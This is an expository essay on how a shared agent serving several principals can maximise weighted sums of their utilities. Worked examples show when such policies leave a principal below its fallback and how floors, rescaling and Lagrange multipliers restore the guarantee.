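# Weighted-sum policies and the guarantee that no principal ends up worse off

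## What do principals want from a shared agent, and what can each fall back on?

A shared agent is a person, organisation or machine that makes decisions on behalf of several parties, its principals. A trustee who manages one estate for three heirs is a shared agent, and so is an AI system that works for a whole department. Principals rarely want exactly the same things, so the agent needs a rule for settling their differences. One rule, from welfare economics, gives every principal a fixed weight and has the agent maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. Another, from the bargaining theory that grew out of John Nash's work in 1950, accepts only arrangements that give every principal at least as much as they would have without a shared agent. Many policies satisfy both rules, but some that maximise the weighted sum leave a principal with less than that.

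Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider individuals, companies or states deciding whether to build or otherwise obtain an agent together. These principals must settle how much the agent will prioritise each of them. The agent can be anything that follows a policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do in every circumstance it may meet. Two principals are enough to show the conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben are thinking of paying jointly for one assistant. Ana has no help at present, while Ben already has a good assistant, whom he would have to let go.

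### Utility and its arbitrary scale

Comparing policies requires a measure of how well each one suits Ana and how well it suits Ben. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such a measure from a person's choices between gambles, provided the person's preferences satisfy four axioms. The preferences must be complete (of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good) and transitive (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). They must be continuous, meaning that if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. They must also satisfy independence, meaning that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, never reverses the order between them. A person whose preferences satisfy these axioms is called vNM-rational, after von Neumann and Morgenstern, and chooses as if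 maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives the full construction. An outcome's utility is the probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise.

Suppose Ben rates outcomes on a scale from 0, where the shared agent does nothing for him, to 10, where it works for him alone. If he is indifferent between keeping his own assistant and a gamble with an 80% chance of a 10 and a 20% chance of a 0, then keeping his assistant is worth 8 to him. Ana's scale has the same endpoints. She is indifferent between carrying on alone and a gamble with a 20% chance of a 10 and an 80% chance of a 0, so carrying on alone is worth 2 to her.

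The numbers 0 and 10 are chosen for convenience, like the numbers a thermometer assigns to freezing and boiling. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so Ben's 8 and Ana's 2 don't show that Ben is better off than Ana. But if a policy gives Ben less utility than his own assistant does, that remains true after any such rescaling. A guarantee that no principal ends up worse off needs only comparisons like this, between one principal's own utilities. Adding Ana's utility to Ben's also requires deciding how much one unit of Ana's is worth in units of Ben's, and the weights specify this.

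### Feasible outcomes and fallbacks

Each policy the agent could follow gives Ana some expected utility a and Ben some expected utility b. The feasible set contains all such pairs (a, b). Critch and Russell assume that the agent may also choose a policy at random at the outset and then stick with it. Suppose the agent has only three policies, worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If it tosses a fair coin between the first and the third, Ana and Ben each expect 5. Other odds give the other points on the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Randomizing in this way makes the feasible set convex, meaning that whenever two pairs are feasible, so is every pair on the line between them.

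The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes that can't be improved for one principal without making the other worse off. The outcome (4, 4) is on the frontier only without the coin, because the coin makes (5, 5) feasible, and (5, 5) is better for both.

A principal's fallback is the utility it gets if there is no joint agent. Bargaining theorists call the pair of fallbacks the disagreement point, and negotiators speak of a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, use the standard formal definition of a bargaining problem as a pair (S, d), where S is the feasible set and d is the disagreement point. An outcome in S is individually rational if it gives every principal at least its fallback in d. They treat this as a separate requirement from Pareto optimality.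 All the bargaining rules they characterise choose Pareto-optimal outcomes, but some can leave a party with less than its disagreement utility.

For Ana and Ben, let the feasible set contain every pair (a, b) of non-negative numbers with a² + b² at most 100, where a is Ana's and b is Ben's. Its frontier is a quarter of a circle, running from (0, 10), where the agent works only for Ben, to (10, 0), where it works only for Ana. The curve is a simplified way to show that the first bits of help matter most. Starting from (0, 10), raising Ana to 2 lowers Ben by only 0.20, while raising her from 6 to 7 lowers him by 0.86.

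The fallbacks are 2 for Ana and 8 for Ben. The point (2, 8) lies inside the feasible set, since 2² + 8² = 68 is less than 100, so both can gain from sharing. For instance, (4, 9) is feasible and better for each. On the frontier, Ana gets exactly her fallback at (2, 9.80) and Ben gets exactly his at (6, 8). The frontier points between these two are acceptable to both. Beyond the first, Ana would rather carry on alone, and beyond the second, Ben would rather keep his assistant. Ana can gain at most 4 and Ben at most 1.80, because Ben's fallback is already good.

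### Harsanyi's theorem

Nothing so far explains why anyone would want the agent to maximise a weighted sum. The best-known argument is due to the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about how a society should rank policies, but the reasoning carries over to any group with a common decision-maker. It has three premises:

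- Each principal is vNM-rational.
- The group, or the agent that chooses for it, is vNM-rational too.
- The group respects unanimous preferences: if every principal finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group.

These assumptions imply that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, w₁a + w₂b, with no negative weights, perhaps plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

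In outline, the proof first shows that the group's utility depends only on Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, a and b. If two prospects give Ana the same expected utility and also give Ben the same expected utility, both principals are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. A half-and-half mix of any two prospects gives each principal an expected utility halfway between its values under the two prospects. Because the group is vNM-rational, its utility must also land halfway. The same holds for mixes in any other proportion, so the group's utility is a linear function of a and b plus a constant.

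The unanimity premise comes in several strengths. If it requires only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are, the weights may be negative. Hänni gives the extreme example of a group that maximises the negative of the sum of its members' utilities, which satisfies this premise but works against all of them. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate.

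The theorem also requires the principals to agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, consider its failure to extend to people with different subjective probabilities a serious challenge to its use. Critch and Russell illustrate the failure with two people about to share a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90% sure that the cake is red, the other 90% sure that it is green. If a robot gives the whole cake to whichever of them guessed the colour, each expects 27, against 20 from an even split. A robot that applies fixed weights once it has seen the colour cannot do this, because it would give the winner the whole cake only if the winner had at least two thirds of the total weight, and the two people cannot both have that much. Critch and Russell show that the weights must shift over time towards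 the principal whose predictions come true. For simplicity, Ana and Ben agree on all probabilities.

The theorem is strong when its conditions hold, and people who design AI systems have used it. The post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI meant to serve everybody may make a choice that is bad for every person it serves if it maximises anything other than a weighted sum of their utilities. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models from human feedback, cites the theorem to justify adding up the utilities of all users.

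### Which weights, and where the fallback went

The theorem shows that weights exist but not what they are, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* before adding axioms that determine them. Those axioms lead to relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities so that the worst alternative counts 0 and the best counts 1, then adds them. *The Sign Estimator* reaches an unweighted sum more simply, by assuming that the group treats users symmetrically. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's tastes, and concluded that such an observer would rank policies by average utility. Mongin and Pivato report an objection, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, that an observer who has set aside all their own preferences has lost so much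 personal identity that it is unclear who is judging.

Each of these proposals has to bring in something from outside the theorem. Harsanyi observed that even two people with identical preferences between gambles may have different absolute levels of utility, because such preferences determine neither the zero point nor the scale.

The premises cover how Ana, Ben and the group each rank prospects and what happens when Ana and Ben agree, but not what either would fall back on without the group. A group that cares only about Ana, with weight 1 on her utility and 0 on Ben's, satisfies all three premises as stated above, and its agent would choose (10, 0). If we strengthen the unanimity premise so that a gain for one principal that leaves the other no worse off always counts as an improvement, Ben's weight must be positive. But it may still be a thousandth of Ana's, and at that weight he gets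 about 0.01.

Adding the fallback to the agent's options does not ensure that neither principal ends up worse off. Suppose the agent could dissolve itself and return both principals to (2, 8). Ben would prefer this to any policy that gives him less than 8, but Ana would object to losing whatever she had above 2. They disagree, so the unanimity premise does not apply. A commenter on the CEV post proposed the missing condition, that the AI should leave no one with lower expected utility than if there were no AI, and added that it conflicts with the other axioms. The premise in tension with it is that the group is vNM-rational.

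### Every frontier point has its weights

When the feasible set is convex, every point on its Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum. Critch and Russell prove this geometric fact as their Polytope Lemma. It is close to Harsanyi's theorem and easily confused with it. At any frontier point, some straight line touches the set and has the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights. On the quarter circle, the point (2.8, 9.6) maximises 7a + 24b, with a sum of 250, and every other feasible pair yields less.

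The result requires convexity. In the example with three policies and no coin, (4, 4) is on the frontier, but no weights select it, because with weights that add up to 1 it scores 4 and one of the lopsided policies always scores at least 5. The converse, that any policy maximizing a weighted sum is on the frontier, can fail when a weight is zero, although Critch and Russell state the result as an equivalence. An agent that puts zero weight on Ben is indifferent between (10, 0) and (10, 5), if both are available, and may pick (10, 0), needlessly leaving Ben 5 units worse off. This can't happen when both principals have positive weights.

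So each point on the acceptable stretch from (2, 9.80) to (6, 8) has weights that lead to it, and an arbitrator who had already settled on one of those points could work out its weights afterwards. An agent of the kind Harsanyi describes can't do this, because its weights are set before anyone looks at what Ben could get elsewhere. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to artificial agents with several principals, states that the same weights hold in every state and under every policy. Relative utilitarianism, for example, gives equal weights here, since both scales run from 0 to 10 over the feasible set. Equal weights send the agent to (7.07, 7.07), where Ben is worse off than if he had kept his own assistant.

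## When does maximising a weighted sum leave a principal below its fallback?

Equal weights select the outcome (7.07, 7.07), which leaves Ana 5.07 better off than she would be alone and Ben 0.93 worse off than he would be with his own assistant. The agent passes over a range of outcomes that would leave both better off than their fallbacks, because the weighted sum doesn't take those fallbacks into account.

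### How the sum picks a point

At (6, 8), Ben gets exactly his fallback. For a very small move in Ana's favour from any point (a, b) on the quarter circle, Ben loses a/b times what Ana gains, so at (6, 8) he loses 0.75 per unit of her gain. An agent that weights the two equally makes that trade because it raises the sum. Ben's loss per unit rises to 0.88 at (6.60, 7.51) and to 1 at (7.07, 7.07), where the agent stops. There, Ana has gained 1.07, Ben is 0.93 below his fallback, and the sum has risen from 14 to 14.14.

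Other weights change only the ratio a/b at which the agent stops. If Ana's weight is w₁ and Ben's is w₂, it stops where a/b equals w₁/w₂.

Neither fallback enters the calculation. The agent would still choose (7.07, 7.07) if Ben's assistant quit and his fallback dropped from 8 to 1, or if he found a better assistant, worth 9 to him. Having the agent add up gains over the fallbacks instead of utilities doesn't help either. The sum of the gains is (a − 2) + (b − 8) = a + b − 10, and subtracting 10 from every outcome's score doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. Equal weights leave Ben no worse off only if his fallback is 7.07 or less. For any given weights, then, the better a principal's fallback, the more likely it is that sharing the agent will make that principal worse off.

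### The same preferences on a different scale

Suppose Ana now reports her utilities on a scale from 0 to 20. Her preferences and the agent's options are unchanged, but the agent now maximises 2a + b, in terms of her old scale, and chooses (8.94, 4.47), which leaves Ben 3.53 below his fallback. If Ben alone had doubled his scale, the agent would have chosen (4.47, 8.94), and both would have gained from sharing. If both had doubled their scales, the choice would have stayed at (7.07, 7.07). Whether Ben ends up below his fallback, and by how much, therefore depends on a choice of units that is unrelated to what either of them wants.

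Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, draws two conclusions from this. In practice, bargainers can easily manipulate a rule that adds up raw utilities by stretching the scales on which they declare them. In theory, such a rule isn't strictly well defined for utilities without a fixed scale, so the problem would remain even if Ana were honest.

### A straight frontier

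On the quarter circle, a small change in the weights has a small effect. Moving from equal weights to 51 for Ana and 49 for Ben shifts the outcome from (7.07, 7.07) to (7.21, 6.93). The shift is small because the curve makes Ben lose more with each further unit Ana gains.

Suppose the shared assistant has ten hours a week to divide, and every hour is worth 1 to whichever principal gets it. The frontier is the straight line a + b = 10, so each unit Ana gains takes one unit from Ben. Let the fallbacks be 2 for Ana and 6 for Ben. Both principals accept any division between (2, 8) and (4, 6). But an agent that gives Ana slightly more weight raises its weighted sum with every hour it moves from Ben to her, so it ends at (10, 0), which leaves Ben 6 below his fallback. If it gives Ben slightly more weight, it ends at (0, 10), which leaves Ana 2 below hers. At exactly equal weights every division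 scores 10, so maximising the sum doesn't favour the acceptable divisions over the others.

Straight frontiers arise whenever an agent divides something that each principal values at a constant rate. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, discusses the standard case, in which two people who care only about expected money divide a dollar. Peitler's rule, a form of relative utilitarianism, permits the arbitrator to give the entire dollar to either of them. Neither ends up below their fallback if both would otherwise get nothing. But if one could get 20 cents elsewhere and the other 60, giving either of them the whole dollar would leave the other below their fallback. Few frontiers in practice are perfectly straight, but on a nearly straight one, a small difference in weights still moves the outcome most of the way to one end.

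### Fixing the scale by a rule

Because the choice of units can change the result, one remedy is to fix the units by a rule. Relative utilitarianism does this by scaling each person's utilities from their worst option to their best. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from weakened versions of the axioms that Kenneth Arrow proved no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy together. The rule cancels Ana's doubling, because dividing by the length of her scale gives the same numbers whether it runs to 10 or to 20. She can still misreport her preferences in other ways, and Pivato concedes that the assumption that people report their utilities truthfully is false in practice.

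Relative utilitarianism doesn't help Ben, because it leads to equal weights on the quarter circle. It also leads to equal weights on the straight frontier, so every division there ties. Pivato remarks that a rule for a whole society, with no particular fallback, can be read as a bargaining rule in which the status quo is the worst outcome for everyone. This helps explain the failure, because on that reading relative utilitarianism sets Ben's fallback at 0, although he has an assistant worth 8.

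A second difficulty is that the worst option can be almost anything. Suppose the agent could also follow a policy worth 0 to Ana and −10 to Ben, perhaps by deleting his files. Nobody wants this policy, and adding it doesn't change the frontier. But Ben's scale now runs from −10 to 10, twice the length of Ana's, so his weight falls to half of hers and the agent moves to (8.94, 4.47). Dhillon and Mertens knowingly accept this kind of dependence. Their abstract opens by arguing that evidence about how strongly someone prefers one thing to another has to come from comparisons with further alternatives. A rule that uses such evidence must therefore violate Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that a group's ranking of two options shouldn't depend on people's attitudes to any others.

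Some writers prefer to equalise the variance of each person's utilities over all the options, instead of the distance from worst to best. Treutlein (2023) argues against this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* with an example. Two players each have two actions, and the four possible outcomes are worth (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Each player has one action that is better for them whatever the other does, and if both take it they get (0, 0), which serves as the fallback. The two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalising leaves their relative weights equal. The sum is then highest at (−1, 3), where the first player is worse off than at the fallback.

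No outcome in the example gives the first player more than 0, so no bargain could benefit both players. The same problem arises for Ana and Ben, even though they do have bargains that would benefit both. Their positions differ only in their fallbacks. Their feasible set is symmetric, since exchanging a and b leaves the quarter circle unchanged. Any rule that treats the two alike and derives the scales from the feasible set alone must therefore weight them equally and send the agent to (7.07, 7.07).

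Treutlein objects to such outcomes because a rational player who expects to lose from a compromise will decline to join it. If Ben is free to decline, he keeps his own assistant, and Ana gets her fallback of 2 instead of the 7.07 she expected. She would have done better with an agent that offered him 8.

### Scaling from the fallback upwards

Suppose instead that each scale starts at the fallback, which is 2 for Ana and 8 for Ben. A natural choice for the upper end is the most each principal could get under any policy, which is 10 for both. Ana can therefore gain at most 8 and Ben at most 2. Dividing each gain by its maximum gives a unit of Ben's utility four times the weight of a unit of Ana's, and the agent chooses (2.43, 9.70). Both principals end up above their fallbacks, though Ana only slightly.

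This does not hold in general. On the straight frontier, Ana could gain 8 and Ben 4, so Ben's weight is twice Ana's and the agent gives him all ten hours. Ana gets 0, below her fallback of 2. On any straight frontier of this kind, the principal with the better fallback has the smaller maximum gain, and therefore gets the larger weight and receives everything. Treutlein sets aside a bargaining solution proposed by Stuart Armstrong because it too can leave players below the disagreement point.

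The problem comes from the upper end of the scale. Ben gets 10 only in an outcome that Ana would never accept, yet that outcome helps determine how much a unit of his utility counts. This violates a condition that *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls "independence of non-individually-rational alternatives", which requires a solution to depend only on the outcomes that give every party at least its disagreement utility.

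Pivato's version of relative utilitarianism sets the upper end of each principal's utility scale at the ideal point, the most that principal could get while all the others still receive their fallbacks. For the quarter circle the ideal point is (6, 9.80), so Ana's ideal gain is 4 and Ben's is 1.80. The agent maximises (a − 2)/4 + (b − 8)/1.80. This is still a weighted sum, with about 2.2 times as much weight on Ben's utility as on Ana's. The result is (4.10, 9.12), so Ana gains 2.10 and Ben gains 1.12.

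When two principals can both gain from sharing, this scaling leaves neither below their fallback, except possibly in a tie, as a geometric argument shows. The score is 1 at (2, 9.80), where Ben has his whole ideal gain and Ana has none, and at (6, 8), where Ana has her whole ideal gain and Ben has none. The outcomes that score exactly 1 therefore lie on the straight line through these two points, and any outcome that scores more lies above it.

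Suppose some feasible outcome X scored more than 1 but gave Ben less than 8. Every point on the segment from (2, 9.80) to X, except the starting point, lies above the line. The segment crosses b = 8, which the line reaches at a = 6, so Ana gets more than 6 at the crossing. The feasible set is convex, so this crossing point is feasible. But 6 is by definition the most Ana can get while Ben receives 8, so X cannot exist. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that no feasible outcome that leaves Ana below 2 can score more than 1.

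An outcome that leaves a principal below its fallback therefore scores at most 1. If the frontier bulges above the line, as the quarter circle does, some acceptable outcomes score more than 1 and the agent picks one of them. If the frontier runs along the line instead, its outcomes all tie at 1. In the ten-hours example, the ideal point is (4, 8), both ideal gains are 2, and every division scores exactly 1, including (10, 0). The agent then needs another rule to choose among the tied outcomes. Pivato avoids this problem by assuming that the feasible set is strictly convex, which rules out straight stretches of frontier.

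There are arguments for this scale besides its effect on Ben. Pivato imagines an arbitrator who chooses among bargaining rules and whose preferences meet three conditions. First, the arbitrator prefers one rule to another if it gives everyone at least as much in every problem and somebody more in at least one. Second, mixing two rules with the same third rule never reverses the arbitrator's preference between them, even if the odds of the mixture vary from problem to problem. Third, the arbitrator finds a rule that always gives the entire gain to one party exactly as bad as a rule that always gives it to another. Pivato proves that such an arbitrator never prefers any other rule to relative utilitarianism. The result depends mostly on the third condition, which Pivato thinks is reasonable for a neutral arbitrator but unrealistic for the bargainers themselves, who tend to object less to a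 rule that gives them the entire gain.

None of this shows that scaling alone protects fallbacks. Pivato maximises the scaled sum only over outcomes that give every party at least its status quo utility, on the grounds that a bargain requires unanimous consent. Peitler, who derives the same rule from different axioms, considers only bargaining problems in which every available outcome gives each party at least its disagreement utility. With two principals, this restriction can matter only when there is a tie, because otherwise maximising the scaled sum already selects an outcome that leaves neither below its fallback.

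### A third principal

With three principals, even the scale that runs up to the ideal point can leave one of them below its fallback. Suppose Cara joins Ana and Ben, and all three fallbacks are 0. The agent can do nothing for anybody, work for one principal alone, which is worth 1 to that principal and 0 to the others, or take on a project worth 2 to Ana, 2 to Ben and −1 to Cara. As before, it may choose among these policies at random.

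To find Ana's ideal gain, let the agent take on the project with probability p. Cara then loses p on average, so the agent must work for her with probability at least p to bring her back up to 0. That leaves a probability of at most 1 − 2p for working for Ana. She expects 2p from the project and at most 1 − 2p from the agent's work for her, so her total is at most 1 whatever p is. The same calculation gives 1 for Ben. Cara can also get at most 1, which she gets when the agent works only for her. The three ideal gains are equal, so the weights are equal too. The project scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and no other option scores more than 1, so the agent takes on the project for certain and Cara ends up at −1.

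The proof for two principals fails here because Ana and Ben can share the excess. In the earlier argument, mixing an outcome that breached Ben's fallback with an acceptable one would have pushed Ana past her ideal, since no one else could receive the extra utility. Here, tossing a fair coin between the project and working for Cara gives (1, 1, 0). This scores 2, which is more than 1, but neither Ana nor Ben gets more than their ideal gain.

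The incentive to breach the guarantee grows with the number of principals. If there are ten, and a project is worth 2 to nine of them and −1 to the tenth, the same calculation still gives every principal an ideal gain of 1, and the project scores 17. The weights are as even-handed as this method can make them, but the tenth principal's loss only lowers the total from 18 to 17.

Peitler's rule covers any number of parties and would avoid the breach, because it excludes the project on its own. It would choose (1, 1, 0), the acceptable outcome with the highest sum. Cara then gets exactly her fallback, even though other mixtures of the same policies would benefit all three. For example, taking on the project with probability 0.4 and otherwise working for Cara gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.2).

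## Can the weights be chosen so that no one falls below their fallback?

Peitler's rule protects Cara by discarding every outcome that harms her before adding up the scores. For Ana and Ben, we could instead keep all the outcomes and choose better weights. Each acceptable point on the quarter circle maximises some weighted sum, so some weights leave neither of them below their fallback.

### Safe weights

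Let w be Ana's share of the total weight, so that the agent maximises wa + (1 − w)b. It chooses the outcome where a/b equals w/(1 − w). At (2, 9.80), where Ana gets exactly her fallback, a/b is 0.204, so w is 0.170. At (6, 8), where Ben gets exactly his, a/b is 0.75, so w is 0.429. The safe weights for this problem are therefore the shares between 0.170 and 0.429, which lead to outcomes that both principals accept. For example, a share of 0.3 leads to (3.94, 9.19).

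Now suppose Ben finds a better assistant, worth 9.5 to him. He and Ana can still both gain from sharing, because (2, 9.5) lies inside the quarter circle. But the best outcome for Ana that Ben will accept is now (3.12, 9.5), so the upper limit on her share drops to 0.247. A share of 0.3 still leads to (3.94, 9.19), which now gives Ben 0.31 less than he could get on his own.

An improvement in the shared agent can have the same effect. If Ben's fallback is 8 again and an upgrade doubles what the agent can do for Ana, every feasible pair (a, b) becomes (2a, b) and the safe range becomes 0.048 to 0.273. With a share of 0.3, the agent then chooses (13.02, 7.59), which leaves Ben below his fallback.

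No single share is safe in every case. A share of 0.2 is safe in the three situations above. But if Ana and Ben swap fallbacks, so that hers is 8 and his is 2, the safe range on the original quarter circle is 0.571 to 0.830, which doesn't overlap with any of the earlier ranges. A designer therefore needs to know the options and the fallbacks to pick a safe share.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) is about dividing a limited number of queries among groups of people whose preferences an AI system should learn. The division with the highest average utility can leave one group with very little. The paper proves that, for some positive group weights, at least one division with the highest weighted sum meets every group's minimum. Other divisions may have the same weighted sum but leave a group below its minimum. The proof first finds the best division that meets all the minimums and then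 works out the weights from it.

### Ties and gaps

When the edge of the set of achievable outcomes is straight, no choice of weights guarantees everyone at least their fallback. In the ten-hours example, with fallbacks of 2 and 6, only equal weights could lead to an acceptable division, and they leave every division tied, including those that put someone below their fallback.

Critch calls this problem "BATNA dominance" in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). When an agent can choose at random among finitely many policies, its frontier consists of straight edges joined at corners, so choosing weights amounts to choosing an edge or a corner. If part of the chosen edge lies below someone's BATNA, the agent has to aim for a particular part of that edge. Under the heading "Targeting specific expectation pairs", Critch describes a more general form of the difficulty. If the principals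 agree on an exact pair of expected utilities that is not a corner, maximising the weighted sum guarantees only some point on the same edge. He considers these the two easiest of six open problems in negotiating over a shared agent. He suggests modifying the principals' utility functions slightly so that the frontier becomes curved, but leaves the form of the modification to later work.

Changing the utilities of outcomes won't curve an edge that comes from tossing a coin. Suppose the assistant works all ten hours for Ana with probability p and all ten for Ben otherwise. The expected utilities are averages of the utilities we assign to those two outcomes, so the edge stays straight whatever we assign. The modification has to depend on p itself, as entropy does. Entropy measures how random a choice is, and is 0 for a certain choice and 0.69 for a fair coin. If we add 0.1 times the entropy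 to the agent's score, each share of the weight has exactly one best p. A share of 0.496 for Ana gives p = 0.3 and expected utilities of (3, 7). The adjustment does create safe weights, but only between 0.493 and 0.498. Halving the entropy term would halve that range.

Without randomisation, some policies on the frontier may not be selected by any weights. If both fallbacks are 3 in the earlier example, with policies worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the only acceptable policy is (4, 4), which no weights select. Allowing a coin toss between policies makes every point on the frontier optimal for some weights, but the frontier becomes a straight line, with the same ties as before.

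A limited set of options doesn't always cause this problem. The queries in *Who Should We Listen to More?* also come in whole numbers, yet suitable weights exist. Each group's most useful queries come first, so further queries bring diminishing returns, and the possible divisions have no gap like the one that keeps weighted sums from selecting (4, 4).

### Maximising subject to floors

The principals can enforce the fallbacks directly, without searching for weights that happen to respect them. As in Peitler's rule, they maximise the weighted sum only over outcomes that leave no one below their fallback. This picks (4, 4) in the example with three policies. With ten hours to divide and equal weights, it rules out the unacceptable divisions, but the acceptable ones still tie.

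On the quarter circle, equal weights pull the agent towards (7.07, 7.07). Ben's floor stops it at (6, 8), where the sum is 14.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this problem back into an ordinary weighted sum. Attach a price μ to Ben's floor and have the agent maximise

a + b + μ(b − 8).

The last term is a penalty if Ben gets less than 8 and a bonus if he gets more. Since −8μ is constant, the agent chooses as if it were maximising a + (1 + μ)b. It chooses (6, 8) when the ratio of the weights, 1/(1 + μ), equals 6/8, so μ is 1/3. Ben's weight rises from 1 to 4/3 while Ana's stays at 1, so her share of the total is 3/7, or 0.429, which is the upper limit of the safe range. Ana's floor needs no penalty term, because at (6, 8) she is well above 2.

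No acceptable outcome has a sum above 14. At an acceptable outcome, b − 8 is never negative, so the extra term never lowers the score. An acceptable outcome with a sum above 14 would therefore have an adjusted score above 14, but the highest adjusted score of any feasible outcome is 14, which (6, 8) reaches with an extra term of zero.

The number 1/3 is also the shadow price of Ben's floor, the rate at which the best sum falls as the floor rises. If the floor rises from 8 to 8.1, the agent moves to (5.86, 8.1) and the sum falls by 0.036, close to a third of 0.1. For larger increases, this rate underestimates the loss. At a rate of 1/3, raising the floor to 9.5 would reduce the sum by 0.5, to 13.5, but the sum actually falls to 12.62. The shadow price at that floor is 2.04, because on the quarter circle each further unit for Ben takes more from Ana than the last. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in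 *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that the old price always gives an upper limit on the new optimum, so a designer can get an optimistic estimate without solving the problem again.

The same calculation works for Ana, Ben and Cara. Their best acceptable outcome is (1, 1, 0), an even mix of the project, worth (2, 2, −1), and working for Cara. If Cara's weight is v, the project scores 4 − v and working for her scores v. The agent is willing to mix the two only if these scores are equal, so v must be 2. This is twice Cara's original weight, and the shadow price of her floor is 1.

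Yet even with the correct weights, the agent may breach Cara's floor. When v is 2, the project and working for Cara both score 2, as does every mixture of them. The agent may therefore take on the project for certain, which leaves Cara at −1. If v is slightly below 2, the agent always takes on the project. If v is slightly above 2, it works only for Cara and the others get nothing. The adjusted weights make (1, 1, 0) one of several tied outcomes, so the agent still needs the floor to select it.

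In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for AI systems whose decisions affect many people. They assume that each person's utility is a linear function of a fixed list of features of the system's output, which makes the set of achievable effects on people convex. If at least one outcome meets all the floors, the best such outcome maximises a weighted sum in which each person's weight is the original one plus a non-negative extra, which is zero for everyone strictly above their floor.

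Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested this on real preference data, including comparisons of language model responses by 2,387 people. Their baseline picks between two responses at random. Three methods left some people worse off than that baseline: maximising the plain weighted sum, the usual training on everyone's pooled comparisons, and a rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, though average welfare was lower. The random baseline is easier to meet than Ben's, since he has a good assistant to go back to. The guarantee applies to utilities estimated from people's choices, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that it is only approximate if the features leave out something people care about.

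Suitable weights can also fail to exist when a principal's fallback can only just be met. Suppose Ben's fallback is 10 and Ana's is 0, and the only acceptable outcome gives Ana 0 and Ben 10. As long as Ana's weight is positive, the agent gives her more than 0, however large Ben's weight is. The usual way to exclude such cases is to require at least one outcome that gives every principal strictly more than its fallback.

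### Decisions over time

An assistant makes many choices, and each one affects later ones. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process. At each step the assistant is in some state and takes an action, which gives each principal a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A principal's utility is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, slightly below 1, per step. Adding floors on these utilities gives a constrained Markov decision process.

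Comparing policies one by one is hopeless, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Tercan and Ozay set out the standard alternative, a linear programme whose unknowns are visit frequencies. For an agent with several principals, it works like this:

1. For every state s and action x, let ρ(s, x) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes x in s. These numbers can't be negative.
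2. Make the visits balance. For every state, the discounted number of visits must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of moves into it from all states.
3. Write each principal's utility as the sum, over all states and actions, of ρ(s, x) times that principal's reward for taking x in s. Require this sum to be at least the principal's fallback.
4. Maximise the weighted sum of these utilities. The objective and all the constraints are linear in ρ, so ordinary software can solve the problem. It also returns the shadow price of each floor.
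5. Recover the policy. In state s, the agent takes action x with probability ρ(s, x) divided by the sum of ρ(s, x′) over all actions x′ available there.

This works because the possible visit frequencies form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and each point in it comes from a policy that randomises its action afresh in each state. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) includes a proof that Lagrange multipliers exist whenever some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. In such problems, the feasible set is convex even if the agent does not randomise between policies at the start.

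Without floors, a single policy is best whatever state the agent starts in. Tercan and Ozay point out that with constraints, the best policy for one starting state may not be the best for another, which matters for whether such an agent chooses consistently.

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't write down the linear programme, but it can find the weights by trial. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe the usual rule in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The agent follows a policy that maximises the current weighted sum for a while, then compares what each principal received with that principal's floor. It raises a principal's weight in proportion to any shortfall and lowers it in proportion to any surplus, but never below the original weight. Then it repeats the process with the new weights.

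On the quarter circle, suppose the agent repeatedly raises Ben's weight by 0.2 for each unit he is short of his fallback of 8. His weight goes from 1 to 1.19, 1.26 and 1.29, approaching 4/3, and his utility goes from 7.07 to 7.64, 7.83 and 7.91, approaching 8. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the dominant method in practice adds penalty weights for the constraints to PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

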